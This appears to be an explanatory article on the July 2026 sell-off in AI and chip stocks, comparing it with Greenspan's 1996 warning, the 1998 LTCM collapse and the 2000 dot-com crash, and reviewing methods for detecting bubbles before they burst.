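# Comparisons with 1996, 1998 and 2000 in the July 2026 fall in AI stocks

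## The fall in AI stocks in July 2026

In July 2026 the shares of companies that supply the artificial intelligence industry, especially chipmakers, had their worst month since the financial crisis of 2008. Many of these shares had doubled or tripled in the first half of the year and had largely recovered from two abrupt drops in June. The July sell-off lasted longer, until a sharp two-day rebound ended it, at least for that month. Investors argued over whether a long boom had paused or finished, and commentators often compared the fall with episodes in 1996, 1998 and 2000.

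Newspapers report such falls using indices, which combine the prices of many shares into one number. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, or SOX, tracks 30 large chipmakers. The Nasdaq Composite covers all the shares listed on the Nasdaq, an American exchange with many technology companies, and the Nasdaq-100 covers its 100 largest companies outside finance. The S&P 500 tracks about 500 large American companies across all industries. South Korea's main index, the KOSPI, is relevant because two makers of memory chips, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, accounted for about half of it in mid-2026. A drawdown is the percentage fall from a peak to a later low. Investors call a drawdown of 10% a correction and one of 20% a bear market. A share that loses 30% must then gain 43% to return to its earlier price.

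Most AI chips go to a few giant cloud companies called hyperscalers, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet. Their spending on data centres and chips is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on assets that last for years, and it provides the chipmakers' revenue. According to Roytburg (2026), in *‘A lot of panic around the AI investment’*, the credit-rating agency Moody's expected the six largest hyperscalers to spend roughly $785 billion in 2026 and close to $1 trillion in 2027, and described the eventual return as unclear.

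People disagreed throughout about whether this was a bubble, a rise in prices beyond what expected future profits can justify, sustained by buyers who hope to sell at a higher price. Because that definition depends on a forecast, people can agree on the prices and still disagree about whether there is a bubble. A common first check is the price-earnings ratio, the share price divided by yearly profit per share, which is called "forward" if the profit is a forecast. By 17 July the shares of Micron, the largest American memory-chip maker, had nearly tripled since the start of the year. Yet van Doorn, in *19 (mostly) tech stocks that have fallen at least 25% in July*, found that its forward ratio had dropped from 7.9 to 5.7, because analysts had raised their profit forecasts faster than the price had risen. A ratio that low can mean that a share is cheap or that investors do not expect the profits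 to last. Investors had some reason to doubt Micron's profits, because its revenue fell by 49% in its 2023 financial year.

### From the June records to the July lows

American share indices began June at record highs, led by AI companies, according to ABC News' *Wall Street inches to more records thanks to booming AI stocks* (2026). The Nasdaq-100 set its highest close on 2 June. The first sharp fall came on Friday 5 June. Broadcom, which designs AI chips, had published a weak report earlier that week, and new government figures showed more hiring in May than forecasters had expected, which made a rise in interest rates more likely. SOX fell 10.3%, its largest one-day fall since March 2020, and chipmakers lost about $1.3 trillion in market value, according to Reuters' *US listed chipmakers' slump erases $1.3 trillion in stock market value* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite fell 4.18%, its worst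 day since April 2025, according to The News International's *Nasdaq posts biggest drop since 2025 as investors dump AI stocks* (2026). In Seoul, the KOSPI fell 5.54% that Friday and 8.29% the following Monday, The Korea Times (2026) reported.

Buyers returned quickly. SOX reached a new record on 22 June, and the KOSPI closed that day at 9,114.55. The next day the KOSPI fell 9.99% to 8,203.84, according to Financial News' *It's Exactly Like the Peak of the Dot-Com Bubble* (2026). The fall spread to New York, where the Nasdaq-100 closed 3.3% lower. Trading Economics' *US Stocks Close Lower on Tech Selloff* (2026) attributed this to growing doubt that the hyperscalers' spending would pay off. The losses were again brief, and at the end of June SOX was only two or three per cent below its record.

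July opened with a much steadier decline. SOX dropped 6.3% on the 1st and 12% over two sessions. Axios' *Why AI and semiconductor stocks stumbled* (2026) listed falls of about 10% or more at KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials, which make equipment for chip factories. Emerging Europe's *Memory loss* traced the selling to a Bloomberg report that Meta, the owner of Facebook and one of the largest buyers of AI chips, planned to rent out spare computing power. A buyer with spare capacity may order fewer chips. It also competes with companies whose whole business is renting out AI computers. Two of these fell sharply in the next session, CoreWeave by almost 14% and Nebius by 17%.

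On 7 July Samsung announced an operating profit more than 1,800% higher than a year earlier, but its shares closed nearly 7% lower. SOX fell 4.65% the same day, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq sinks as AI worries hit chipmakers* (2026), and Intel lost 9.7%. Axios' *Chip stocks plunge despite strong report from Samsung* (2026) quoted an analyst who called chip shares "priced for perfection", meaning that their prices already assumed better than excellent results. On 16 July Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips, beat forecasts and promised to spend more on new plant, but its shares also fell, by more than 3%. By the close on 17 July SOX was down 18.2% for the month.

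Alphabet's results on 22 July shifted attention from the companies selling chips to those buying them. Alphabet reported the largest quarterly profit in corporate history, with cloud revenue up 82%. It also raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to as much as $205 billion, from $91 billion the year before, and its shares then had their worst day of the year. On Monday 27 July, the Chinese memory maker CXMT began trading in Shanghai and rose 466%. On Tuesday, the KOSPI fell 10.8%. The Nasdaq-100 briefly entered a correction the same day and closed 9.5% below its 2 June record, according to Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026).

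Stocks fell further on Wednesday 29 July, although some accounts treat that Tuesday as the low. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, left interest rates unchanged, while three of the twelve members of its rate-setting committee wanted to raise them. Oil jumped 7.3% as fighting resumed in the war with Iran. The Nasdaq-100 closed 11% below its record, according to The Standard's *Wall Street closes down sharply after Fed holds rates unchanged*. The Nasdaq Composite closed at 24,442.94, which Choe (2026), in *Dow drops over 1,100 points*, put at 9.8% below its record.

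AI stocks began to recover within hours. After the close that evening, Microsoft reported 43% revenue growth at its cloud business, Azure, and on Thursday evening Amazon reported 37% growth at its own. Microsoft's shares rose 15.5% and Amazon's 15%. Microsoft's rise added nearly $450 billion to its market value, the largest one-day gain by any company in Wall Street history, according to *The big bounce*, a Philstar column by the fund manager Philequity. A large forced seller also left the market that week when the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which had bet on AI with borrowed money, sold most of its listed shares in one block. SOX gained 8.3% over the last two days of July.

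### How large the fall was, and how narrow

*Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market* (Vlastelica, 2026) reports that SOX fell 21% in July, its worst month since October 2008, and that the companies in it lost $2.2 trillion of market value. It also reports that the index closed up or down by at least 4% on nearly half the trading days, and moved by at least 2% between its high and its low in each of the 22 sessions. At the end of July the index was still 23% below its record of 22 June. The drawdown on 29 July, before a two-day rebound, works out at about 29%.

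Three companies account for about $1 trillion of the loss. TSMC's American-traded shares fell 15%, which cost more than $380 billion because the company is so large. Micron fell 29%, its steepest monthly drop in more than a decade, and Intel fell 35%, its steepest since September 2000. Sandisk, which makes flash memory, lost almost half its value, but it had risen 858% in the first half of the year, so someone who bought in January still had nearly five times the original stake at the end of July.

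The size of the index's fall also depends on the starting date. On 28 July SOX was 24.5% below its June record, according to Dow Jones' *Nasdaq-100 Is on the Edge of Correction Territory*. Axios measured the loss from 2 June and put it at only 4.5%. Much of chip investors' July loss reversed gains from the three weeks before the peak.

Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, and Broadcom both rose over the month, but ended it lower than they were on 22 June. The shares that fell most were those of memory makers, chipmaking equipment companies and Intel, which had risen fastest in the spring. By mid-July, a fund that holds the SOX shares had lost 20% since its peak, while Nvidia had lost close to 3%, according to figures in Axios' *Investors blink on the AI trade*.

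Many shares outside technology rose. Gupta and Roberts (2026) wrote in *Rotation, not reckoning*, a note for clients of J.P. Morgan's private bank, that healthcare companies gained about 9% and financial companies about 5% while SOX lost nearly 24%. The S&P 500 ended July just below its record, and a version that counts every company equally, so that the technology giants carry no extra weight, reached a new high. Investors call this a rotation, because money moves from one group of shares to another instead of leaving the market. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an older index of 30 large companies, had also set a record in early July while chip shares lost 12% in two days (The Next Web, *The AI chip trade cracked this week*, 2026).

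The pattern did not hold on 29 July, when most American shares fell together and industrial companies fell more than technology companies. Oil prices and interest rates explain much of that day's fall, and both hurt companies with no connection to AI, so the day is weak evidence that trouble in chips was spreading. The July fall was too short to show how the broad market would respond to a chip slump that lasted a year.

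### South Korea and borrowed money

The KOSPI fell even more than the SOX, in large part because small investors had borrowed to buy shares. Leverage is the ratio of an investor's total holdings, including those bought with borrowed money, to the investor's own money. When the holdings lose value, the lender demands more cash or collateral, which is known as a margin call. If the investor can't pay, the broker sells the shares at the market price. These sales push prices down further and set off more margin calls.

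Many Koreans also held leveraged exchange-traded funds tied to a single share, either Samsung or SK Hynix. These funds have to sell when the share falls. A fund that has $100 of investors' money and promises twice the share's daily move must hold $200 of exposure. If the share falls 10%, the exposure shrinks to $180 and the investors' money to $80. To restore the ratio, the fund must sell $20 of exposure before the day ends, leaving $160. After a rise, it has to buy. With enough money in such funds, this trading makes falls larger and can do the same to rises.

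Both mechanisms were already visible on 23 June. Bloomberg's *Stocks Slide as Wall Street Gets AI Wake-Up Call* cited market watchers who pointed to forced sales by retail investors and selling tied to the single-share funds. By then, the head of the Korean regulator had expressed regret over approving those funds so early, Outlook Money reported. According to Philequity's column, more than 1.2 million retail accounts had faced margin calls by 13 July, and brokers had fully liquidated an estimated 320,000 to 360,000 of them. These figures are hard to check, which the wide range in the second reflects.

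Other small investors kept buying. On 28 July foreigners sold a net 4.98 trillion won ($3.41 billion) of Korean shares and retail investors bought 4.32 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *'Black Tuesday'* (2026). SK Hynix fell 14.65% that day and Samsung 13.39%. The exchange used its circuit breaker, which stops all trading for 20 minutes once the index has fallen by more than 8%, for the eighth time in 2026. After two more days of losses, the KOSPI closed near 5,600 on 30 July, almost 39% below its level of 22 June.

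On 31 July the KOSPI rose 17.91%, to 6,595.45, the largest one-day gain in its history. It had gained more than 10% in a day only once before, in October 2008. SK Hynix touched the exchange's 30% daily limit and Samsung gained 26.81%. Lee (2026), in *KOSPI rockets 18% in record-breaking rally*, credited the American cloud results and a purchase of SK Hynix shares by the chairman of its parent group. This time foreigners bought a net 7.22 trillion won of shares, and retail investors sold 8.25 trillion. Lee wrote that the rally erased the losses of the previous three sessions. That is true of Samsung, but SK Hynix was still about 9% down, having fallen 29.9% and then risen 29.95%.

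The KOSPI still lost 22% in July, its worst month since 2008. On the day of the rebound, a JPMorgan strategist estimated that the leveraged funds had nearly finished selling and that hedge funds had cut their Korean leverage by about 90%. If so, borrowed money would contribute less to the next fall. Stricter rules also took effect that Friday, including an increase in the minimum deposit for trading the single-share funds from 10 million won to 30 million won.

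### The causes reported at the time

Nearly every account of the fall mentions doubts about capex. Investors feared that the hyperscalers would not earn enough from AI to justify the spending and would eventually cut it. Alphabet added to the worry by spending more in the quarter than its operations brought in. But no hyperscaler had cut its capex. Amazon and Microsoft reaffirmed their plans in the last week of July, and Meta raised the lower end of its capex range.

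Another proposed cause was higher expected interest rates. The Federal Reserve's new chairman, Kevin Warsh, had taken a tougher line on inflation in June, and investors came to expect a rate rise later in the year. Higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits, and AI companies' share prices depend on such profits more than most. Gupta and Roberts observed that the strongest AI shares peaked soon after Warsh's first meeting. But in early July, chip shares fell 12% in two days even though a weak jobs report that week had made a rate rise much less likely. Rates probably made investors less forgiving, but this evidence suggests they did not start the fall.

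Chinese competition came from both AI models and memory chips. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and similar open models, which anyone can download and run, gave companies a cheaper alternative to American ones. In UnHerd (2026), the academic John Rapley argued that businesses were already switching to Chinese models to hold down costs, and that this put the future revenue of American AI companies in doubt. The fear for chipmakers was that models needing less computing power would need fewer chips. CXMT's stock market debut also suggested that memory might become more plentiful, but analysts who follow the industry were largely unconvinced. Matt Bryson of the investment firm Wedbush told Roytburg that CXMT's chips were going mostly into Chinese computers and phones, and that China still lacked the machines that print the finest circuits.

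Bryson's better argument was that if the hyperscalers were cutting their orders, the price of memory for immediate delivery would fall at once, because the industry is small enough for everyone to notice. Contract prices for the third quarter were settling 20% to 30% higher. That is good evidence that demand had not yet weakened, but it is much less useful for judging demand in 2028, which share prices also depend on. Charles Lemonides, who runs the investment firm Valueworks, thought the chipmakers' profit margins were so far above their historical norm that they were bound to shrink, though he left the timing open.

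Leverage in Korea and at Situational Awareness also contributed to the fall. It explains the speed of the fall better than its start, since lenders make margin calls only after prices have dropped. Some of the selling was ordinary profit-taking by people who had tripled their money in six months.

### Three precedents

The comparisons with earlier markets began before July. Financial News ran a headline drawing a comparison with the peak of the dot-com bubble on 24 June, a day after the KOSPI fell by almost 10%. Over the following weeks, commentators drew on three episodes from the American boom in internet and technology shares in the late 1990s.

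In December 1996 Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan asked how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices too high. Technology shares kept rising for more than three years. If 2026 resembled 1996, the people warning of a bubble might be right about prices but years early, and an investor who sold on their advice would miss large gains before prices fell.

The 1998 comparison is with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had borrowed many times its own money and collapsed in the late summer of that year. American shares reached their low within weeks and then climbed to new records. Philequity's column compared the fund to Situational Awareness. A fund that has to meet margin calls sells at any price, and the selling pressure ends once it has finished. On this view, the low of 29 July reflected one investor's forced selling, and buyers could treat it as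 an opportunity.

The comparison with 2000 implies the bleakest forecast. The Nasdaq Composite peaked that March and lost more than three quarters of its value over the next two and a half years, with several strong rallies on the way down. If 2026 followed the same pattern, SOX had peaked on 22 June, and the rebound at the end of July would draw buyers back in before prices fell further. Axios cited Warren Buffett's comparison of investors in 2000 to guests at a ball who all plan to leave just before midnight, in a room where the clocks have no hands.

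People who cite 1996 and people who cite 2000 may agree that AI shares are overpriced, but they disagree about how long that can last. The comparison with 1998 depends on who had been selling and whether they had finished, not on what the shares were worth.

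## Greenspan's 1996 question and its return in 2026

Alan Greenspan used the phrase "irrational exuberance" on 5 December 1996, at the annual dinner of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. His lecture, *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society*, dealt mostly with American disputes over money since the Revolutionary War, the Federal Reserve's independence, and the difficulty of measuring inflation once an economy sells software and legal opinions as well as copper and steel. The phrase appears in a single paragraph about share prices.

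### What Greenspan asked

Greenspan raised the subject of share prices while discussing inflation. A central bank tries to keep prices stable, and he asked which prices that should include. He thought the prices of goods and services clearly mattered, but he was less sure about the prices of shares and property, which are claims on future goods and services.

Greenspan went on to explain why high share prices could be sound. Low inflation makes the future less uncertain, so investors accept a smaller reward for taking risks and pay more for the same profits. He then asked, "how do we know when irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values", which would leave them open to a long, unexpected decline like Japan's.

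Greenspan offered a respectable explanation for high American share prices and asked how anyone could tell when prices had risen beyond what it could justify. He did not say that shares were overpriced. His example of Japan also points to the danger of a long slump. The Nikkei index peaked at the end of 1989 and was still nearly 50% below that peak seven years later.

Greenspan went straight on to ask what a central bank should do about such a judgment when it sets interest rates, a question people quote much less often. He answered that it need not worry about a collapsing bubble unless the collapse threatens production, jobs or price stability, and pointed out that the 1987 crash had done the economy little harm. But he also warned against complacency and concluded that the Fed had to weigh asset prices as part of its ordinary work. By that standard, a fall like the one in July 2026, which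 left the S&P 500 close to its record, would have given the Fed little reason to act.

Greenspan returned to the subject more bluntly in testimony to Congress on 26 February 1997. In the passage reproduced in NYU Stern's *Alan Greenspan's Views on Risk Premiums*, he said that investors seemed to think the Fed would succeed indefinitely, although nobody had repealed the business cycle. He added that history showed investors to be prone to "waves of optimism" that drive up asset prices. He said another recession would come "some day", but gave no specific date in the passage.

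### The evidence the Fed had heard two days earlier

On 3 December 1996 the economists John Campbell of Harvard and Robert Shiller of Yale testified before the Federal Reserve Board that the long-run outlook for American shares was poor. The magazine CFO later wrote that Shiller had evidently made a deep impression on Greenspan, but this is a guess based on the dates. Greenspan's paragraph on share prices mentions neither economist, and its only remark about price-earnings ratios, that they tend to be high when inflation is low, helps to justify high prices.

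Campbell and Shiller compared share prices with profits and dividends over more than a century. A recession can cut a single year's profits sharply and make shares look expensive when they are not. To avoid this, Campbell and Shiller divided the price of the S&P index by its average inflation-adjusted profit over the previous ten years, a ratio now called CAPE, for "cyclically adjusted price-earnings". They published a version of their testimony in 1998 and an extended one, *Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook*, in 2001. The 2001 paper puts the historical average of CAPE at 16 and its highest value before the 1990s at 28, in 1929. When Greenspan spoke, CAPE was at levels last seen in 1929, according to Real Investment Advice's *Irrational exuberance then and now*.

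A ratio that far above normal can come down because profits or dividends catch up with the price, or because the price falls. To find out which usually happened, Campbell and Shiller looked at what followed each extreme in the ratio of dividends to price until the ratio next crossed its average, which it had done 29 times since 1872. The starting ratio explained 63% of the variation in price changes over those periods but only 0.25% of the variation in dividend growth, so nearly all of the adjustment had come through prices.

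The wait for a crossing, however, had ranged from one year to twenty. The dividend ratio explained less than 1% of the variation in share prices over a single year, while CAPE explained 30% over ten years. Campbell and Shiller compared an expensive market to a high place on a mountain, where a climber may well find a way higher but will probably be back near the bottom on a random day years later. Their evidence gave the Fed some reason to expect poor returns over the next decade, but almost none to expect them in 1997.

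An expensive market can give shareholders lower returns without crashing. The Chicago Fed's *Whither the Stock Market?* (1998) illustrated this with a formula. If the dividend yield (yearly dividends divided by price) stays constant, a shareholder's return is that yield plus the growth rate of dividends. In 1997 the yield was 2%, the lowest on record, against an average of about 4.4% between 1927 and 1995. If dividends grew 2.5% a year faster than inflation, which is high by past standards, the real return would be 4.5% a year, compared with 7% since the Second World War, even though share prices would not fall. For shares to keep returning 11.9%, as they had in the three years to 1995, dividends would have to grow by 9.9% a year, compared with a long-run average of 1.1%.

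Some people thought the old averages no longer applied. Warren Buffett told his shareholders in March 1998 that prices were justified as long as interest rates stayed low and companies kept earning remarkable returns on their capital. Campbell and Shiller replied to several such arguments, including the one about low inflation that Greenspan had used. They wrote that low inflation might explain why investors paid so much without making it rational to do so, and that the link between inflation and share prices had weakened in the late 1990s anyway. Their case was weaker in France, Germany, Italy and some other European countries, where high prices had tended to come before faster dividend growth, as they should if investors were forecasting well. But those records covered less than thirty years, so they are weak evidence either way.

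### What the indices did next

Shares fell worldwide at first, as Marshall (2026) recalls in *Alan Greenspan was on a pedestal until everything crashed*, but the fall was mild by the standards of 2026. Tokyo closed about 3% lower on 6 December. In New York, the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost more than 2% in early trading but ended the day less than 1% down. The S&P 500 had set a record by mid-January.

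The table follows $100 invested on the day of the speech to the Nasdaq Composite's peak and then to its low, excluding dividends. The last column is an estimate for someone who sold that day and held Treasury bills, short-term loans to the US government that paid around 5% a year for most of the period.

| Date | Nasdaq Composite | $100 in the Nasdaq | S&P 500 | $100 in the S&P 500 | $100 in Treasury bills |
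|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 1996 | 1,300 | $100 | 744 | $100 | $100 |
| 10 March 2000 | 5,048 | $388 | 1,395 | $187 | $117 |
| 9 October 2002 | 1,114 | $86 | 777 | $104 | $129 |

The Nasdaq Composite nearly quadrupled in 39 months and then lost 78% in the next 31. At the peak, someone who had sold Nasdaq shares on the night of the speech was $271 behind someone who had kept them, but at the low the seller was $43 ahead. For the S&P 500, the seller was $25 ahead at the low, or about $16 after counting the holder's dividends.

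Few investors would have collected those gains. Doing so meant holding cash for almost six years, including three in which their neighbours were getting rich, and then buying close to the bottom. A seller who bought the Nasdaq Composite at its peak had $26 left in October 2002. One who never bought back was behind again by the end of 2003, when the Composite had passed 2,000 and the original $100 would have been worth about $154 if left in the index, against about $130 in bills.

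It is fair to call Greenspan's warning right but early for technology shares, because the Nasdaq Composite later fell below its level on the night of the speech. It is harder to credit the warning for the market as a whole. The S&P 500 stayed above its level at the time of the speech even at the worst point of the dot-com crash, and first closed below it in February 2009, during a banking crisis that had begun with mortgages.

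Campbell and Shiller's forecast is easier to judge because it specified a period. They had led the Fed to expect a poor decade, but by December 2006, ten years after their testimony, the S&P 500 had nearly doubled to about 1,410, a rise of about half after inflation. Their method was much more accurate from January 2000, when CAPE stood at a record 44.9. Their ten-year forecast from the dividend ratio implied that shares would lose roughly half their real value, and the actual loss was about 40%. CAPE implied an even larger fall, which they did not find credible because no past decade had begun from anywhere near that level. The two decades overlap, so this is thin evidence, but it suggests that valuation was a much better guide at the extreme prices of 2000 than at the merely high prices of 1996.

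### Why the phrase came back in June 2026

Greenspan died on Monday 22 June 2026, aged 100, the day SOX set its record, so writers were looking back at his most famous phrase in the same week that AI shares began to fall.

People were already comparing 2026 with the late 1990s before Greenspan died. *'Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported on 8 June, after the Nasdaq's fall the previous Friday, that a prominent analyst feared a bubble was popping. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, said in early June that "there's a lot of exuberance out there". Greenspan's death gave many more people an occasion to make the comparison, but it had nothing to do with the price of chip shares, so the number of times Greenspan's phrase appeared that week is not evidence of a bubble.

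On the day Greenspan died, Fox News Radio's *Did Alan Greenspan Warn Us About Today's AI Boom?* (2026) asked Phil Rosen, chief market strategist at the investment firm ProCap Financial, whether the 1996 warning described the current market. The programme asked about prices and mood, but not about when they might change.

Abrams (2026) made the fullest use of the phrase on 28 June, in *Irrational exuberance*, a *Fortune* magazine newsletter. Abrams wrote that shares were again trading at "baffling valuations" and that the moment felt eerily like the one Greenspan had named, but gave no date for a fall. Abrams also found an earlier warning in the magazine's archive. In 1959 Greenspan, then a 33-year-old adviser, told *Fortune* that he was worried about "over-exuberance" and that the market had enough spare money to feed a speculative boom.

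Other writers remembered Greenspan without applying his phrase to AI. In National Memo's *RIP Alan Greenspan* (2026), published on 22 June, the economist Dean Baker blamed him for missing two huge bubbles whose collapse caused recessions. That criticism fits poorly with the picture of Greenspan as the man who saw the crash coming. Marshall, writing on 26 June, recalled a 2005 speech in which Greenspan found only "a little froth" in a housing market that was about to collapse, and urged Kevin Warsh, the Fed's new chairman, to take housing bubbles seriously.

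In July the comparison moved from 1996 towards 2000. Satyajit Das, a former banker who writes about financial speculation, published an essay in the *New Indian Express* on 10 July, and an extended version appeared on the website Naked Capitalism six days later. In *Déjà Vu All Over Again!*, Das (2026) likened SpaceX's stock market debut and the AI share sales expected to follow it to the run-up to the dot-com crash. He described SpaceX as an unwieldy collection of businesses, some established, like satellite broadband, and others barely begun, like data centres in orbit. He also recalled that after the earlier boom, telecoms companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, start-ups such as Pets.com failed, and even the shares of Amazon and Microsoft took years to recover.

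Of these writers, Das came closest to meaning "about to fall", because he compared 2026 with the months just before a crash, but he too left the date open. He also wrote that the Nasdaq fell about 80% between March and October 2000, when that fall actually took until October 2002. Someone who expected it to take seven months would have thought it was over by the end of 2000, but the Composite went on to lose more than half its remaining value.

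Yves Smith, who runs Naked Capitalism, wrote in introducing the essay that AI shares seemed more overvalued than internet shares had been, but that Smith could not find the same excitement. In the late 1990s, people left secure professional jobs to join internet companies, and business school graduates raised $5 million on a five-page plan. If Smith is right, "irrational exuberance" describes 2026 poorly even if prices were too high, because the phrase refers to a state of mind. South Korea, where small investors are heavily in debt, is the obvious counterexample.

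On 7 October, Mark (2026) used the 1996 speech to argue the opposite in *Greenspan called it irrational exuberance. The Nasdaq quadrupled anyway*, citing it as an example of how costly it can be to heed a warning. The Nasdaq did roughly quadruple between the speech and March 2000, but it had lost the whole gain by October 2002.

### From "overpriced" to "about to fall"

The bearish use of 1996 depends on four claims:

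1. Investors can push share prices well above what future profits justify, and hold them there for years.
2. They had done this with AI shares by June 2026.
3. Overpriced shares eventually fall, or at least earn their owners little.
4. The July sell-off was the beginning of that fall.

Greenspan's lecture supports the idea that a whole market can become overpriced. He took this as given, and Japan was a good example. But he was asking how anyone could recognise overpricing while it was happening, so he is an odd authority for the view that AI shares had become overpriced, which needs to be supported with figures from 2026.

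The *Shiller Quarterly Market Forecast 2Q2026* (2026), which uses Shiller's own method, gives a CAPE of 36.5 for the S&P 500, higher than in 1929 or 1996 but lower than in January 2000. From this it derives an expected return of 3.2% a year over ten years, before inflation. Dividends make up nearly two-thirds of that return, and the index itself would rise by about 1.25% a year, or 13% over the decade. The document also has a commercial purpose, since it promotes a family of indices that Shiller created with the bank Barclays to pick out cheaper shares, but the forecast follows from the same reasoning as the 1996 testimony.

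That is reasonable evidence that American shares as a whole were expensive, but much weaker support for the claim about AI shares. CAPE compares today's price with average profits over the past ten years, so a company whose profits have just multiplied will look expensive even if the new profits last. Micron, for example, was cheap relative to its forecast profits in July, and an average of past profits can't show whether those forecasts would hold.

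Campbell and Shiller collected a century of evidence for the claim that overpriced shares eventually bring disappointing returns, though their own 1996 forecast failed. The claim also allows for very different outcomes, since a decade in which the S&P 500 gains 13% could include a crash and a recovery, several more years of boom followed by a crash, or no crash at all.

The argument breaks down when applied to July 2026, because Greenspan gave no date and Campbell and Shiller had found that valuation is almost no help in predicting the coming year. In *The P/E Ratio and Stock Market Performance*, Shen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, looked for a signal that works over shorter periods. Shen subtracted the interest rate on Treasury bills from the earnings yield, which is yearly profit divided by price. When the difference was unusually low, meaning that shares offered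 little compared with cash, the S&P 500 lost an average of 0.35% in the following month. In other months it gained an average of 1.10%. The signal was useful across thirty years but failed in the late boom. It was negative for the last year and a half of Shen's data, up to the middle of 2000, yet share prices rose substantially over that time.

The optimistic comparison with 1996 has the same gap. People who point out that the Nasdaq quadrupled after Greenspan's warning assume that June 2026 corresponds to December 1996. It might equally correspond to December 1999, when the Nasdaq Composite ended the month at about 4,070. Shares were overpriced then too, and far more so than in 1996 by Campbell and Shiller's measure. The index rose another 24% over the next ten weeks, then lost nearly four-fifths of its peak value.

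## Whether a bubble can be recognised before it bursts

In January 2026, two well-known investors disagreed about whether the American stock market was in a bubble. Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the investment firm GMO, wrote in *Valuing AI* (Grantham, 2026) that it had been in one for a long time. Owen Lamont, a former finance professor who manages money at Acadian Asset Management, thought it was expensive but not yet in a bubble, as he wrote in *We Are Not in an AI Bubble*. Much of their disagreement comes from how they define "bubble".

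GMO calls any price a bubble if it is more than two standard deviations above its long-run trend, after inflation. The standard deviation measures how far a price typically strays from the trend. If those departures followed a bell curve, a price would be that high about 2% of the time. Applying the rule requires no opinion about AI, but if a technology permanently raised profits, the resulting rise in prices would look like a bubble until the trend caught up. GMO studied more than 300 cases that met its definition and found only a few permanent shifts, including oil after 1970 and India's stock market.

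For Lamont, a bubble requires a price rise that feeds on itself, speculative trading, and an obviously overvalued asset. He applies this test to the whole American market, so a mania confined to a few shares would not qualify. Excessive spending on data centres would not qualify either, unless share prices were also clearly too high.

The Chicago economist Eugene Fama doubts that the word "bubble" is useful. He has challenged people who believe in bubbles to find a systematic way to identify them in advance. Greenspan raised a similar question in 1996.

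### A test for explosive prices

One approach looks at how prices grow and avoids estimating what a share is worth. Suppose investors require a return of r a year. Today's price should then equal what they expect the share and its dividend to be worth in a year, divided by 1 + r. The present value of all future dividends satisfies that condition. So does a higher price, as long as investors expect the excess, B, to grow at the rate r:

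B today = expected B next year ÷ (1 + r)

If r is 10%, someone who overpays by $10 needs the excess to grow to $11 in a year and about $26 in ten. Dividends will never cover it, so each owner depends on the next buyer to pay it. If there is also a 10% chance each year that the excess vanishes, it has to grow by 22% a year while it lasts. This compounding should be visible in the price.

Phillips, Wu and Yu (2011), in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq*, searched for it with a regression that predicts each month's price from the month before:

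yₜ = α + δyₜ₋₁ + (recent changes in y) + εₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the inflation-adjusted index, and ε is the month's surprise. If the coefficient δ is below one, the effect of a surprise fades. If δ is exactly one, the effect is permanent but does not grow, which is roughly how share prices normally behave. If δ is above one, the effect grows, and at 1.03, for example, it doubles in about two years. The test checks whether the estimate of δ is further above one than chance would be likely to produce.

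A single estimate over several decades can easily miss a bubble, because the crash makes the whole series look as if it returns to normal. Phillips, Wu and Yu therefore started with a short stretch of data and reran the regression each time they added a month. They date the start of a bubble to the month when the test statistic first passes a threshold, and the end to the month when it drops back below. Each estimate uses only the data available by that month, so an analyst could run the test while prices are still rising.

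For the Nasdaq, they dated the start of exuberance to mid-1995, about a year and a half before Greenspan's speech. Dividends showed no similar pattern. On this evidence, Greenspan noticed the exuberance late, though he spoke well before the crash.

The date would not have helped an investor much. The Nasdaq Composite stood at about 930 at the end of June 1995, and even at the bottom of the crash it was about a fifth higher. Someone who sold then could never have bought back at a lower price, although with interest on Treasury bills, the seller would have been modestly ahead for a while around the low. The dividend comparison is also less persuasive than it sounds, because many technology companies paid no dividends in the 1990s and investors were valuing them on profits expected years later.

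### What the test finds in AI shares

*Is There an AI Bubble?* (April 2026) applies a version of the test to twelve large technology and chip companies from 2018 to 2026. It dates a bubble in Nvidia from November 2023 to September 2024. It also finds a bubble in TSMC from September 2025 and a more intense one in Micron from October 2025, both still under way when the data ended. It finds shorter episodes in Palantir, Broadcom and the equipment maker ASML.

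TSMC and Micron were two of the three companies that lost the most market value in July, which supports the test. But TSMC fell less than the chip index, and anyone who sold Micron when its episode began would have missed its price nearly tripling in 2026. An episode can also end without a crash. Nvidia's shares, for example, were more than 50% higher a year after September 2024.

A more basic difficulty is that prices can grow explosively because profits do. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) names this as the method's main limitation, especially for young technologies. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) tries to correct for it. The ordinary test finds explosive prices for Microsoft, Alphabet, Tesla and, most strongly, Nvidia, four of the "Magnificent Seven", the largest American technology companies. The paper then estimates how each company's share price moved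 with its revenue and research spending per share between 2006 and 2019, leaving out bubble periods, and tests only the part of the later price that those figures can't explain.

After the correction, the signal of explosive growth disappears for Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. It remains for Tesla, and a new, weaker one appears for Apple. Apple's signal may well be spurious, because revenue and research spending explained only about 41% of the movement in its price, compared with 74% to 96% for the five companies whose corrected prices showed no explosive growth.

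Both April papers find that Nvidia's price had grown explosively, but the second also finds that its business had grown enough to account for the rise. This is evidence against calling Nvidia a bubble, provided that revenue is a sound measure of value. Nvidia's revenue comes largely from the hyperscalers' capex. If they are spending too much, that revenue is inflated too, and adjusting the price for revenue will hide evidence of a real bubble as well as remove false alarms.

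### What happened after other industries doubled

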